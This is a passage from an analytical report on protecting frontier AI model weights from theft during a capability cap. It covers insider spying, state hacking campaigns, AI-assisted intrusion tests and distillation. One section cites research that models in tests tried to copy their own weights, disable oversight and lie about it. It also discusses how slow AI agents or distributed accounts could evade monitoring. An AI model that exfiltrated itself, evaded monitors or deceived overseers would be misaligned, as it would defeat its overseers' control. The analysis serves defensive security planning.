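A foreign service can also lose its sources when they change jobs. Klehr and Haynes quote a 1947 message in which Moscow complained that its supply of atomic information had shrunk because three of its people, almost certainly Hall, Greenglass and Seborer, had moved to other jobs. Moscow wanted to get Seborer back into Los Alamos, and he applied for a civilian post there that May but withdrew a month later. His departure mattered because the bomb programme kept producing new secrets, whereas an employee who leaves after copying a model at the capability ceiling has no need to come back.

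### Grimes's model of leaks

The physicist David Robert Grimes published a similar formula in 2016 to test whether large conspiracies could stay secret. He wanted to know, for example, how soon someone would have exposed a faked moon landing. His chance of exposure within t years is

1 - e^(-t × (1 - (1 - p)^N))

where p is the chance that any one participant reveals the secret in a year. For small groups this is almost the same as the insider formula.

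Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency (NSA) internet surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed, the Tuskegee study that left Black men with syphilis untreated, and flawed forensic work at the FBI. His lowest estimate was about four in a million per person per year. At that rate, a moon hoax involving 411,000 people would have had a 95% chance of being exposed within 3.7 years, while a secret kept by about 2,500 people would have a 5% chance of being exposed within five years. The same rate gives a 0.2% chance that model weights are stolen within ten years if 50 people have access to them, and a 4% chance if 1,000 do.

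Those reassuring figures rest on weak data. The estimated rate may be too high, because it is based on three secrets that all came out and leaves out any that never did. It may also be far too low, because Grimes counted roughly the NSA's whole workforce, about 30,000 people, for the agency's programme, and most of them probably knew nothing about it. If only 1,000 knew, the rate for that case is thirty times higher. The FBI case, with about 500 people, gave a rate dozens of times higher than the one he used.

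Grimes's calculation also has a mathematical flaw. He multiplied the elapsed time by the risk for the group's current size, so if the group shrinks as members die, his cumulative chance of exposure rises and then falls. That is impossible, because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. Multiplying together the chances of keeping the secret in each successive year avoids the error, and a company whose access list changes during a cap would have to calculate its risk this way.

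A bigger problem with applying Grimes's model to weights is that it covers people who go public, as Snowden did. Spies try to hide what they take, and foreign intelligence services recruit them on a larger scale than anyone recruits whistleblowers. When most Americans first learned of the Manhattan Project in August 1945, the Soviet Union had already been receiving intelligence on it for years.

### Thefts and alleged spying at AI companies

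The clearest case at an AI company involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. From May 2022, he copied material from confidential files into a note-taking app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Over about a year, he took more than a thousand files on the chips, networking and software of Google's AI supercomputers. During this time he was dealing with two technology companies in China, one of which he had founded. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at the office door to make it look as if he was at work.

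Google discovered the uploads in December 2023, about 19 months after they began. Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024, and in January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The charges did not concern model weights. His method relied on a note-taking app, which couldn't handle a thousand-gigabyte file, so the case is more relevant to the theft of designs and algorithms, which are small. Still, one of the world's largest technology companies failed to notice an insider using fairly crude methods for longer than a stolen model now stays valuable.

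In October 2026, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, TechSpot reported. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. Limiting access to the weights does not protect against hidden recorders. A foreign intelligence service could use recordings of executives to learn who has access, who is unhappy at work and when the company plans to move a model.

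We can't estimate a yearly rate of weight theft from Ding's conviction, because it is a single case and involved other secrets. Many people could probably attempt to steal weights, since Dean estimated that about 1,000 employees at the leading companies had access at the end of 2024.

### Shorter lists

Cutting the access list is the simplest way to reduce N. Under the formula, going from 1,000 people to 50 divides the risk by twenty when the risk is small. A shorter list also makes recruits easier to vet, because a company that hires ten people a year for a sensitive team can examine each more closely than one that hires 200.

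Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on the security levels, thinks short access lists are practical. He told the magazine AI Frontiers, for its article *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), that most work at AI laboratories would not require direct access to the full weights of a frontier model. Researchers can send the model questions or run approved experiments without being able to copy the file. Under a cap, when nobody is training a larger model, even fewer people should need direct access.

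An official access list can leave out people who could steal the weights. Snowden had worked as a systems administrator, a job that often gives access to far more than the person needs to read. Technicians who replace disks, engineers who maintain the encryption system and managers who can add names to the list should all be counted in N. A company that counts only its researchers could easily believe it has 50 insiders when it has 200.

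### Requiring two people

A two-person rule makes any access to the weights depend on a second authorised employee. Let m = N × r × T be the number of people who can be expected to become willing to steal during the cap. If one is enough, the chance of theft is about 1 - e^(-m). If a theft takes two, and any two willing people can find each other, it falls to

1 - e^(-m) × (1 + m)

For 50 people at the Los Alamos rate over ten years, m is 0.5 and a two-person rule cuts the chance from 39% to 9%. At a rate of 1 in 30,000, the rule cuts it from 1.7% to about 0.01%. For 1,000 people at the Los Alamos rate, m is 10 and the rule barely helps, because there would be plenty of willing partners. The rule therefore works best when the access list is already short.

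Insiders willing to steal may never find each other. The four spies at Los Alamos do not seem to have known about one another, but their Soviet handlers did know, and the same courier, Harry Gold, collected material from both Fuchs and Greenglass. A state that had recruited two employees could introduce them. Walker and his relatives already knew each other, as did the Seborer brothers.

The second person may also be careless rather than disloyal. Ding's colleague scanned a badge as a favour, and colleagues do each other many favours over ten years of working together. If the second signatory approves requests out of habit, the one-person formula applies again. Rotating the pairs would help, as would choosing the two people in each pair from different organisations or, under an agreement, from rival countries.

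There is little evidence from practice on how well two-person rules and monitoring prevent insider theft. After Snowden's leaks in 2013, the NSA began to require two authorised people to approve decisions involving sensitive data, monitored staff for unusual behaviour and ran independent audits, according to AI Frontiers. Yet Harold Martin, a contractor who had been taking classified material home since the 1990s, continued until his arrest in August 2016. The new rules may have stopped others, or they may not have applied to his work. Armed forces have used two-person rules for nuclear weapons for decades without a known theft of a warhead, but they also use guards, locks and codes, and nobody has compared the results with and without the second person.

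### Checking people again and again

If vetting stops a fraction d of would-be thieves before they act, the theft rate falls from r to r × (1 - d). At the Los Alamos rate, vetting would have to stop about 90% of would-be thieves to keep the total risk from 50 people within 5% over ten years.

The United States used to reinvestigate people with top-secret clearances about every five years. It now uses "continuous vetting", automatically checking criminal, financial and other records and following up when something changes. This helps because many known spies passed their first checks honestly and turned later. A new debt or an unexplained trip might now be found within weeks instead of years.

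Vetting would not have caught everyone. Klehr and Haynes recount that security officers examined Seborer and his brother Stuart repeatedly in 1949 and 1950 and found communist associations but no hint of espionage. The investigations still kept Stuart from getting a clearance, and Seborer, the only man in his Navy unit without one, resigned in 1951. Hall lost his own clearance in June 1946 over left-wing magazines and a joking letter from a relative. Vetting removed all three from secret work without discovering what they had done, and by then the atomic secrets had already been stolen.

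Polygraph tests add little confidence. Montes passed one in 1994 while she was spying, and the FBI never gave Hanssen one. In 2003, the US National Research Council considered a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the ten would also fail about 1,600 innocent people. At that rate, each round of testing on a team of 50, which probably has no spy, would produce about eight false alarms.

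Investigators caught most of these people in other ways. Decrypted cables exposed Fuchs and Greenglass, an informant exposed Seborer, Walker's former wife called the FBI, and the bureau bought a file on Hanssen from a former Russian intelligence officer. Montes is a partial exception, because a colleague reported her in 1996 and the report helped identify her four years later. An AI company can encourage its staff to report suspicions, but it would depend on its government for the methods with the best record, such as breaking Russian or Chinese codes.

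Slow vetting is another obstacle. A standard government background check can take months or even years, according to AI Frontiers, and Thiergart argued in *Security* that this is too slow for the AI industry. A cap would ease the problem, because a company that isn't racing can wait six months for a new employee.

Excluding foreigners would be a poor substitute for vetting. It would cause a severe loss of talent, since almost half of top-tier AI researchers are originally from China, by one measure that AI Frontiers cites. It would also miss most of the historical cases. Hall, Greenglass and Seborer were all born in New York, and the people in PERSEREC's count were Americans.

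### AI agents with access

Companies increasingly give AI agents the kind of access that employees have. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue that governments should treat these agents as possible insiders, because models in tests have tried to copy their own weights, disable oversight and lie about it. They caution that behaviour in contrived tests does not show what a model will do at work. Most insider rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so they may not cover software. Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing agents under hostile conditions for each use, monitoring them continuously and limiting the harm they could do if both measures failed.

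The insider formula doesn't carry over well to AI agents. Employees have different histories and motives, whereas copies of one model have the same weights and tend to respond to the same situation in the same way. If one copy would help to steal the file, many others probably would too, so the risk depends more on how many different models have access than on the number of copies. A two-person rule therefore gives little protection if both approvers are copies of one model. The second approval should come from a human or from a model with different training.

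## State intrusions that went unnoticed for years

A hacker with an employee's password can do most of what that employee could, without recruiting anyone. State hackers have used such access to stay inside foreign networks for about a year on average in some campaigns, and for five years or more in a few cases. A ten-year cap would give them far more time than a race does. Long stays also undermine the formula in the first section, which treats each year's risk as independent.

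### Volt Typhoon

American agencies attribute the hacking group Volt Typhoon to the Chinese state. In February 2024, their joint advisory *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, available online from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, reported signs that the group had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years. The group's victims ran communications, energy, transport and water systems.

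Once inside a network, the group used little malware. It logged in with real accounts and used Windows' built-in administration tools, so its commands looked like those of the victim's IT staff. It studied each organisation before breaking in and adapted its methods to what it found. In some cases it seems to have used stolen accounts only during working hours. It also sent its traffic through hacked routers in American homes and small offices, which made its logins look local.

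The group kept working to maintain its access after the first break-in. In one network, it copied the database of staff passwords from three servers over four years, presumably to keep up with password changes.

The group had to be removed from both the hacked routers and the victims' own networks. In December 2023, the FBI deleted malware from hundreds of the routers under a court order, though a router became vulnerable again if its owner restarted it without fixing the underlying flaw. The FBI's operation did not clean the victims' networks. The agencies advised victims to disconnect from the internet, reset the passwords of all accounts, and check routers and firewalls for altered settings. A victim that missed one hidden way in might have to repeat the cleanup.

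Many victims learn of an intrusion from someone else. The managers of a small power and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, found out from an FBI phone call in November 2023. Dragos, the security firm that investigated, concluded that Volt Typhoon had been inside the utility's network for more than 300 days.

Volt Typhoon is an imperfect guide to weight theft. According to Digital Watch's *China-linked Volt Typhoon hackers infiltrate US critical infrastructure*, its choice of targets suggests it was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis, not gathering intelligence. It could stay quiet because it had no large amount of data to extract. A weight thief would have to move an enormous file, which gives defenders another chance to notice, but would need to do so only once in ten years and could choose when.

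### Campaigns that stole data

Other groups have stayed for years while taking large amounts of data.

| Campaign | Main targets | Reported stay |
|---|---|---|
| Nortel intrusion | A Canadian maker of telecoms equipment | Nearly ten years |
| APT1 | 141 organisations in many industries | 356 days on average, 1,764 days at most |
| Volt Typhoon | American infrastructure | At least five years in some networks |
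| Salt Typhoon | Telecoms companies and governments | More than three years in one network |
| BRICKSTORM | Law firms and technology companies | 393 days on average |

Hackers who appeared to be working in China had access to Nortel's network from at least 2000 until around the time of the company's bankruptcy in 2009, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2012. They used passwords stolen from seven senior managers, including the chief executive, and took technical papers, research reports and business plans. Nortel noticed in 2004, changed the seven passwords and investigated for about six months, but the hackers had other ways in. An AI company that made the same mistake might report to inspectors that it had dealt with an intrusion while the intruder still had access.

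In 2013, the security firm Mandiant traced the hacking group APT1 to a unit of the Chinese army. The group's longest stay in a victim's network was four years and ten months. It took 6.5 terabytes from one victim in ten months, enough for six copies of a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter. So the size of a weights file offers little protection on a network with an ordinary internet connection.

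The hacking group Salt Typhoon broke into American telephone companies and accessed call records, including those of political figures. Cisco, which makes many of the routers the group attacked, found that in one case the group had kept access for more than three years. In August 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners warned of a sustained Chinese campaign to gain long-term access to infrastructure networks around the world. The targets included government, telecommunications and military systems, according to GovConExec's *NSA, Allied Partners Detail China-Backed Cyberattacks on Critical Networks*.

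The intrusions using BRICKSTORM, a program that gives hackers a hidden way back into a network, most closely resemble the theft an AI company has to fear. Mandiant has investigated them since March 2025 and links them to China. The hackers install the program on equipment that cannot run ordinary security software. A Google security manager told Assured (2025) that they take their time learning where they are and how to stay there unnoticed. They look for source code and other intellectual property behind widely used business software, which could reveal flaws to exploit later against the software's users, including AI companies.

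In many BRICKSTORM cases, Mandiant could not tell how the hackers first got in, because they had been inside for longer than the victim kept its logs. Under a cap, the same gap could hide the theft of model weights. If a company deletes its logs after a year and finds an intruder in the fourth year of the cap, it may never learn whether the intruder stole the weights in the second. Inspectors would then have to assume the theft happened when estimating breakout times. Storing the logs for the whole cap would cost relatively little and could close this gap, provided that the intruder could not alter them.

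### Why the typical stay looks short

These figures seem hard to reconcile with the best-known statistic on the subject, median dwell time. Dwell time is how long an intruder stays in a network before someone detects it. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026*, which draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025, reports a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before.

The median length of stay gives almost no information about the longest stays. If 90 intruders stay for 10 days each and 10 stay for five years each, the median is 10 days, while the average is more than six months. The median would still be 10 days if those 10 intruders stayed for twenty years.

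The short dwell times mostly come from criminals who lock a company's files for ransom, because they have to reveal themselves to get paid. Mandiant says criminal groups aim for immediate impact, while skilled espionage groups and malicious insiders try to stay as long as possible. It attributes the latest rise in median dwell time largely to intruders who hid on devices without the usual monitoring. A company guarding weights under a cap should therefore plan around the espionage cases.

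Even the espionage figures cover only intruders that someone found. Suppose defenders have a 20% chance of finding each hidden intruder in any year, so the average stay lasts between four and five years. Two years after a campaign begins, they will have found 36% of the intruders, and every recorded stay will be under two years. Longer stays can be added to the statistics only later. Google expects companies to keep finding traces of BRICKSTORM for at least two years, according to Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years*. The statistics will also never include intruders who left without anyone noticing.

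### How one lasting foothold changes the odds

An intruder can wait for a mistake. Suppose an engineer briefly leaves a copy of the weights on a poorly protected server once every ten years on average, so the chance in any year is about 10%. An intruder with access for two weeks has about a 0.4% chance of being there when it happens, compared with 41% over five years and 65% over ten. The limits on outgoing data discussed earlier are also less effective against an intruder who can wait. Meanwhile, the intruder might copy encrypted files to try to decrypt later.

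Intrusions that go unnoticed for years have a large effect on a ten-year estimate. Suppose a state has a 5% chance each year of gaining a foothold in a company's network, and an intruder with a foothold has a 10% chance each year of reaching the weights. If defenders remove every intruder by the end of the year, the yearly theft rate is 5% × 10%, or 0.5%, and the total over ten years is 4.9%, just within the budget used so far. Treating each year as a separate attempt gives the same total.

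Now suppose that nobody finds the intruder. Someone who enters in year k can try in that year and every later one, which makes 11 - k tries. The chance of theft within ten years is then the sum, for k from 1 to 10, of

0.05 × 0.95^(k-1) × (1 - 0.9^(11-k))

and comes to 17.6%. Nothing about the state's skill has changed. It still has to succeed at both steps, but it no longer has to succeed at both in the same year.

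| What happens to footholds | Chance of theft within ten years |
|---|---|
| Defenders remove every intruder within the year | 4.9% |
| A search at the end of each year finds half of them | 7.8% |
| Nobody finds them | 17.6% |
| Nobody finds them, and there is a 10% chance that one exists when the cap begins | 22% |
| Nobody finds them, and one certainly exists when the cap begins | 65% |

The inputs are invented, but the results show how misleading an early measurement can be. In the first year the theft rate is 0.5% whether or not intruders stay. If nobody removes them, it rises to 2.9% by the tenth year, even with no change in the attackers' skill or the defences. Even a search that misses half of the intruders each time removes most of the extra risk, so a company might gain more from regular searches than from slightly improving defences that already keep most intruders out.

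A foothold gained before the cap begins carries over into the cap period. If an agreement took effect in 2028, a foothold as old as Volt Typhoon's would date from 2023, before AI companies had built most of their present defences. States that expected an agreement would also have reason to break in beforehand, because a foothold would become more valuable once the cap began.

The safest way to start would be to move the weights to a new building with new machines and new accounts, and destroy the copies on the old network. This would make most of the intruders' existing footholds useless. It would not protect against an intruder in a supplier's network who could tamper with the new machines before delivery, or against malicious code that staff carried across with the company's own software.

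### What AI adds to an attack

The yearly chance of gaining a foothold will not stay at 5%, or at any other figure, for ten years, because AI is changing it quickly. On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest simulated company network without human help. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a rapid advance since April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over AISI's small, weakly defended network, succeeding in three of ten tries.

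AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy test network with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no weak path for the models to find. It had separate zones for office staff, administrators and researchers, and special workstations for privileged accounts. The models started on a computer that could reach the network, but they had no password for the network. They had to take administrator control of the research zone.

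Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra passed the test in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took just over five hours and about $50. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the test network to go unbeaten for much longer.

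The conditions favoured the attackers in several ways, which Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists:

- OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off.
- The network had automatic protection on its computers, but no people or AI systems responding to alarms.
- One of Windows' defences for stored passwords was off, because it worked badly in the simulation.
- The software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
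- An error in a router's settings let the models reach protected servers that they should have had to work towards.

The network was also small and ran entirely on its own machines, without cloud services. AISI points out that few organisations work this way now, though a site built to guard weights probably would. Such a site would also have no outside connection for most of its work, so an attacker would first need a way onto the network, which the test provided from the start.

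RAND assigns $10 million to a standard operation by an intelligence agency, which would pay for almost 60,000 runs at $168 each. Repeating an attack that many times probably helps less than one might expect. In AISI's test, two models always won and one always lost, so the outcome depended almost entirely on which model was attacking, not on luck. A network that withstands ten attacks by one model will probably withstand an eleventh, then fall to a better model on its first attempt. If so, networks are most at risk when new models are released, and a cap would prevent most of those releases.

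A cap would not stop people from improving the software around a model. Booz Allen, an American consulting firm, tested 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos succeeded in full. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that cheap extra software then closed the gap between the models. Hackers could keep making such gains for years with models that the cap allows, although nobody knows how large the gains would be.

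Unless the agreement covered open-weight releases, today's best hacking ability could also be publicly available within the first year of a cap, given the six-to-seven-month lag noted earlier. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that open-weight models cost a fraction as much to run.

Current models still cannot break some targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results on tasks that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard tasks, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the highest category, elite. A well-built SL5 site should present problems closer to the elite tasks than to Zero Energy. If a cap had taken effect at the level of GPT-6 Astra, attackers might have needed human experts to breach such a site throughout the cap.

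### The intrusion at Anthropic

Unlike Zero Energy, a real AI company has people responding to alarms. In October 2026, AI agents run by Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former members of the US government's DOGE cost-cutting team, got into some of Anthropic's business systems. Ifeng's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of Washington Post reporting, includes both companies' accounts.

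Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find security flaws. According to its draft report, the agents found a way in within 12 hours through flaws in commercial software that Anthropic and other companies use for administration and sales. They reached meeting notes, salary and job offer details, and staff chats about advanced AI models. Cathedral concluded that weaknesses in ordinary office software can endanger even the most advanced organisations.

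Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, including some business contacts and basic account records. It denied that they had reached model weights, the code of its AI systems or customers' conversations with its models. Anthropic said Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It switched off the commercial software until the supplier had fixed it, and found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

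Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the implications of its findings for national security, breaking some of the programme's rules and failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had followed good research practice and kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, read the report at the Post's request and thought that the researchers had found a serious problem. He also thought that Anthropic could have managed its software suppliers better, though every company finds this hard.

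On either account, the weights stayed safe, and stealing a model would have taken several more steps. But Ifeng lists salaries, chats and meeting notes among the things the agents saw, and these could help a foreign intelligence service with those steps, much as recordings of executives could. The same-day response is encouraging, but AI agents working at full speed for a few hours are easier to spot than a person who logs in twice a month with someone else's password. A state in no hurry could have its AI agents work just as slowly.

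### Whether the yearly rate would rise or fall

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws first, and a cap would give them years to do so. AISI tried this for two weeks on a test version of its own research platform. The models helped its staff find several real problems, including one that let an attacker impersonate other users, and the staff fixed them. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, from the UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes a similar trial in government cyber defence.

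Software makers are fixing flaws faster than ever. Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, said in a speech that the developers of Linux, which most servers use, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in a single month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). So many fixes also suggest how many flaws had been there for attackers to find. In a capability race, new code brings new flaws, and new models find flaws that older models missed. Under a cap, a company could freeze its software, search it repeatedly with the strongest permitted model and eventually remove nearly every flaw that an attacker with the same model could find.

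Attackers may still move faster. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Unlike an attacker, a defender has to answer for an AI agent that breaks a live system. By late November, the NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said it found nothing new in the weaknesses these attacks exploited (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using freely available hacking software with cheap open models against organisations that had neglected basic security.

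A company with a billion-dollar secret should have basic security in place, so the evidence from careless victims probably overstates its risk. The yearly rate of intrusions through software flaws seems likely to be highest around the start of a cap and to fall over the following years, as long as the company keeps funding repairs. Employees would not become harder to bribe, or suppliers harder to infiltrate, in the same way, and the value of the secret would keep attracting new attempts.

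Repairs also do less about intruders who are already inside, because fixing the flaw that let them in doesn't cancel the passwords they have stolen since. In the earlier example, suppose repairs halve the chance of a new foothold every year, from 5% to 2.5% and so on. If nobody finds the existing footholds, the ten-year chance of theft falls from 17.6% to about 6%, still over budget. If defenders also remove every intruder within the year, it falls to 1%. Defenders would therefore need regular searches as well as better software, and the searches in the first year or two would matter most.

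### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training on a model's answers, lets outsiders obtain its abilities without entering the owner's network. On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The companies had extracted billions of tokens (short pieces of text) in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

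The agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' strategy for developing models (quoted in SecureWorld, *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They also thought the Chinese government probably knew about it (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). Moonshot makes Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model in Raschka's comparison. It is unclear how much of its ability came from distillation and how much from Moonshot's own research.

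A company that copies this way can close the gap under a cap, because the model it copies stays the same instead of being replaced by newer ones, as it would be in a race. If outsiders begin seven months behind and each year of copying removes 30% of the remaining gap, they are about five weeks behind after five years and about six days behind after ten, which leaves them little reason to steal the weights.

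Limits on outgoing data would not prevent this, because answers take up much less space than weights. Five billion tokens of English text come to about 20 gigabytes, a fiftieth the size of a trillion-parameter model. A model could send out that much text in about ten weeks, even at the strict limit of 3.2 kilobytes a second calculated earlier for a ten-year cap.

Companies can look for customers who request suspiciously large amounts of text. The accused firms made this harder by spreading millions of requests across different accounts and platforms, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Collecting the text more slowly would make detection harder still. Collecting five billion tokens in seven months through 1,000 accounts would require about 23,000 tokens a day from each account, which might attract attention. Over ten years, each account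 would need fewer than 1,400 tokens a day, or about a thousand words, and many ordinary customers use more than that.

Distillation still gets an attacker less than stealing the weights would. The attacker needs enough chips to train a model of its own, which a small covert project might lack. That model learns only from the original's answers, and the original refuses to give some of the most dangerous ones. Someone with the weights has none of these problems. Distillation is therefore most useful to well-equipped companies and states, while theft would remain attractive to everyone else.

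The owner could slow the copying by offering its strongest model only to customers whose identity and purpose it had checked, and selling the public a weaker one. Most people would then lose access to the best model until the cap ended.

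## How long governments keep information classified

The American government classifies secrets for ten years by default, and keeps some classified for 75. Even ten years is a long time for a company to protect a file it uses every day. Officials choose these periods by asking how long disclosure would do harm, and the same question applies to weights under a cap. But the periods show only how long a government wants to keep something secret, and many secrets have come out much sooner.

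### Ten years, 25 years and longer

The American rules come from *Executive Order 13526* (Information Security Oversight Office, 2009), which President Barack Obama signed in December 2009. It requires officials who classify information to decide at the start when its secrecy will end. Under the regulation that applies this requirement, *Duration of classification* (eCFR), they first look for a date or event within the next ten years after which the information will no longer be sensitive. If they can't find one, they ordinarily choose ten years, but they may choose up to 25 if ten is too short. The order forbids indefinite classification.

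A shorter classification period ends on schedule unless officials extend it to 25 years. To extend it, they must check that the information still needs protection and try to notify everyone known to hold it.

Records of permanent historical value automatically lose their classification at 25 years, even if nobody has reviewed them. Agency heads can exempt specific information on nine grounds, including that its release would identify a human source, help someone build weapons of mass destruction, weaken American codes or reveal war plans still in effect. Most exemptions end at 50 years. The table also shows the yearly rate of loss that would keep the total chance of exposure to 5%, although the order sets no such target.

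| Longest period | What qualifies | Yearly rate for a 5% total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Most information, by default | 0.51% |
| 25 years | Information that officials expect to stay sensitive for longer | 0.21% |
| 50 years | Information under one of the nine exemptions | 0.10% |
| 75 years | Human sources, key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, and extraordinary cases | 0.07% |

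A panel drawn from several agencies must approve keeping anything secret beyond 75 years. The order appears to be still in force, since the regulations as they stood on 13 August 2026 still applied it.

Two of these rules would suit a capability cap. Officials can set secrecy to end with a particular event, so they could choose the end of the agreement, provided it came within 25 years. One of the nine exemptions covers information that a treaty forbids the United States to declassify automatically or unilaterally at 25 years. The drafters of a cap could include such a clause, which would extend the limit to 50 years. That would be long enough for most versions of MIRI's halt, but not for a permanent one.

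In the United Kingdom, government departments must send the records they have selected for preservation to the National Archives within 20 years, and most then become open to the public. Parliament set the period at 50 years in 1958 and cut it to 30 in 1967 and to 20 in 2010. The government phased in the last cut over ten years from 2013. Departments can keep sensitive records for longer with a minister's approval, and the intelligence agencies hold back most of theirs. The 20-year rule is mainly about public access to history, so it is a weaker guide than the American periods to how long a secret stays dangerous.

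### Secrets with no end date

American nuclear secrets come under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The law defines "Restricted Data" as information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material, and the use of that material for energy. Restricted Data has no automatic declassification date and stays secret until the government decides that releasing it is safe.

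Restricted Data is also unusual in how it becomes secret. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?* that officials must normally act to make information secret, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment anyone creates it. This applies even to a private citizen who has never seen a classified document. In 1976, a Princeton undergraduate, John Aristotle Phillips, designed an atomic bomb on paper using only public sources. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute.

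### Which kind of secret weights resemble

Official classification periods vary because some secrets lose their value faster than others. The Allied plan for landing in Normandy was worth a great deal to a German spy on 5 June 1944 and very little a month later. If a plan leaks in time, commanders can change it. The identity of a human source can matter for as long as the source lives, and exposure may also endanger relatives and discourage others from helping. An agency can sometimes move an exposed source to safety, but that person is no longer useful as a source.

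A weapon design can stay valuable for decades, as the centrifuge designs that Khan stole did. Once another country has a copy, the owner can only try to keep that country from getting the materials and equipment needed to use it.

In a capability race, weights are most like a military plan, because a new model makes the old one obsolete within months. Weights stay useful longer under a cap, which makes them more like a weapon design. An official applying the American rules would probably classify them for the length of the agreement, or for 25 years if it had no known end date. Outsiders might be able to build an equal model sooner, in which case officials could declassify the weights early.

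Weights should be easier to keep secret than a weapon design in one respect, because nobody can memorize them. Reciting a trillion numbers at one per second would take more than 31,000 years. Fuchs could explain much of what he knew about the bomb in conversation, and a retired physicist still remembers the main ideas. An AI engineer who leaves without a copy may remember the training methods but not the weights.

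No one can deduce a model's weights from published science. Physicists in different countries can arrive at the same bomb design because the same physics applies everywhere. But two companies that train models with the same published method will get different weights, since training usually starts from random numbers. The second company might build an equally capable model, but it would have to pay for the computing power, which a cap is meant to deny to outsiders.

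Constant use makes weights harder to protect than a bomb design, which can stay in a safe for years. AI Frontiers suggests fortress-like data centres modelled on the secure facilities where American defence organisations handle classified material. People can read a document in such a facility without taking anything away, but a data centre that serves customers must keep sending out answers.

A secret hacking tool may be a closer comparison because, like model weights, it is a file that works for anyone who has it. The NSA reportedly used EternalBlue, a program that exploited a flaw in Windows, for more than five years. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft had released a patch. Many organisations had not installed the patch, and in May criminals used EternalBlue to spread the WannaCry ransomware to hundreds of thousands of computers.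 EternalBlue no longer worked against machines that had been patched. Defenders could also patch particular flaws that a stolen AI model exploited, but no single patch would make the model useless.

### Whether any law classifies weights

No American law appears to classify the weights of commercial frontier models, and no official proposal seems to call for it. Under the 2009 order, officials can classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. A model that a company built with its own money for its own customers doesn't meet that condition. A model would meet it if the government commissioned the model or took control of it, as might happen under a cap. The order also forbids officials to classify information to restrain competition.

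Classifying a commercial model's weights could make the model almost unusable. Anyone who reproduces, extracts or summarises classified information must carry its markings over to the new document. Lawyers would have to decide whether a model's answers count as extracts from its weights. If so, only people with clearances could read the answers.

The government has so far offered companies help with security. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told agencies to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced AI. Agencies may share intelligence on threats, help vet staff, run mock attacks and strengthen data centres. The public text does not classify any weights. It says a classified annex will follow within 90 days, so there may be rules that the public can't see.

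The government has also restricted who may use a model. On 12 June, the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI. Anthropic cut off every customer to avoid difficulties in complying. Export controls of this kind can apply to privately owned technology without making it a state secret.

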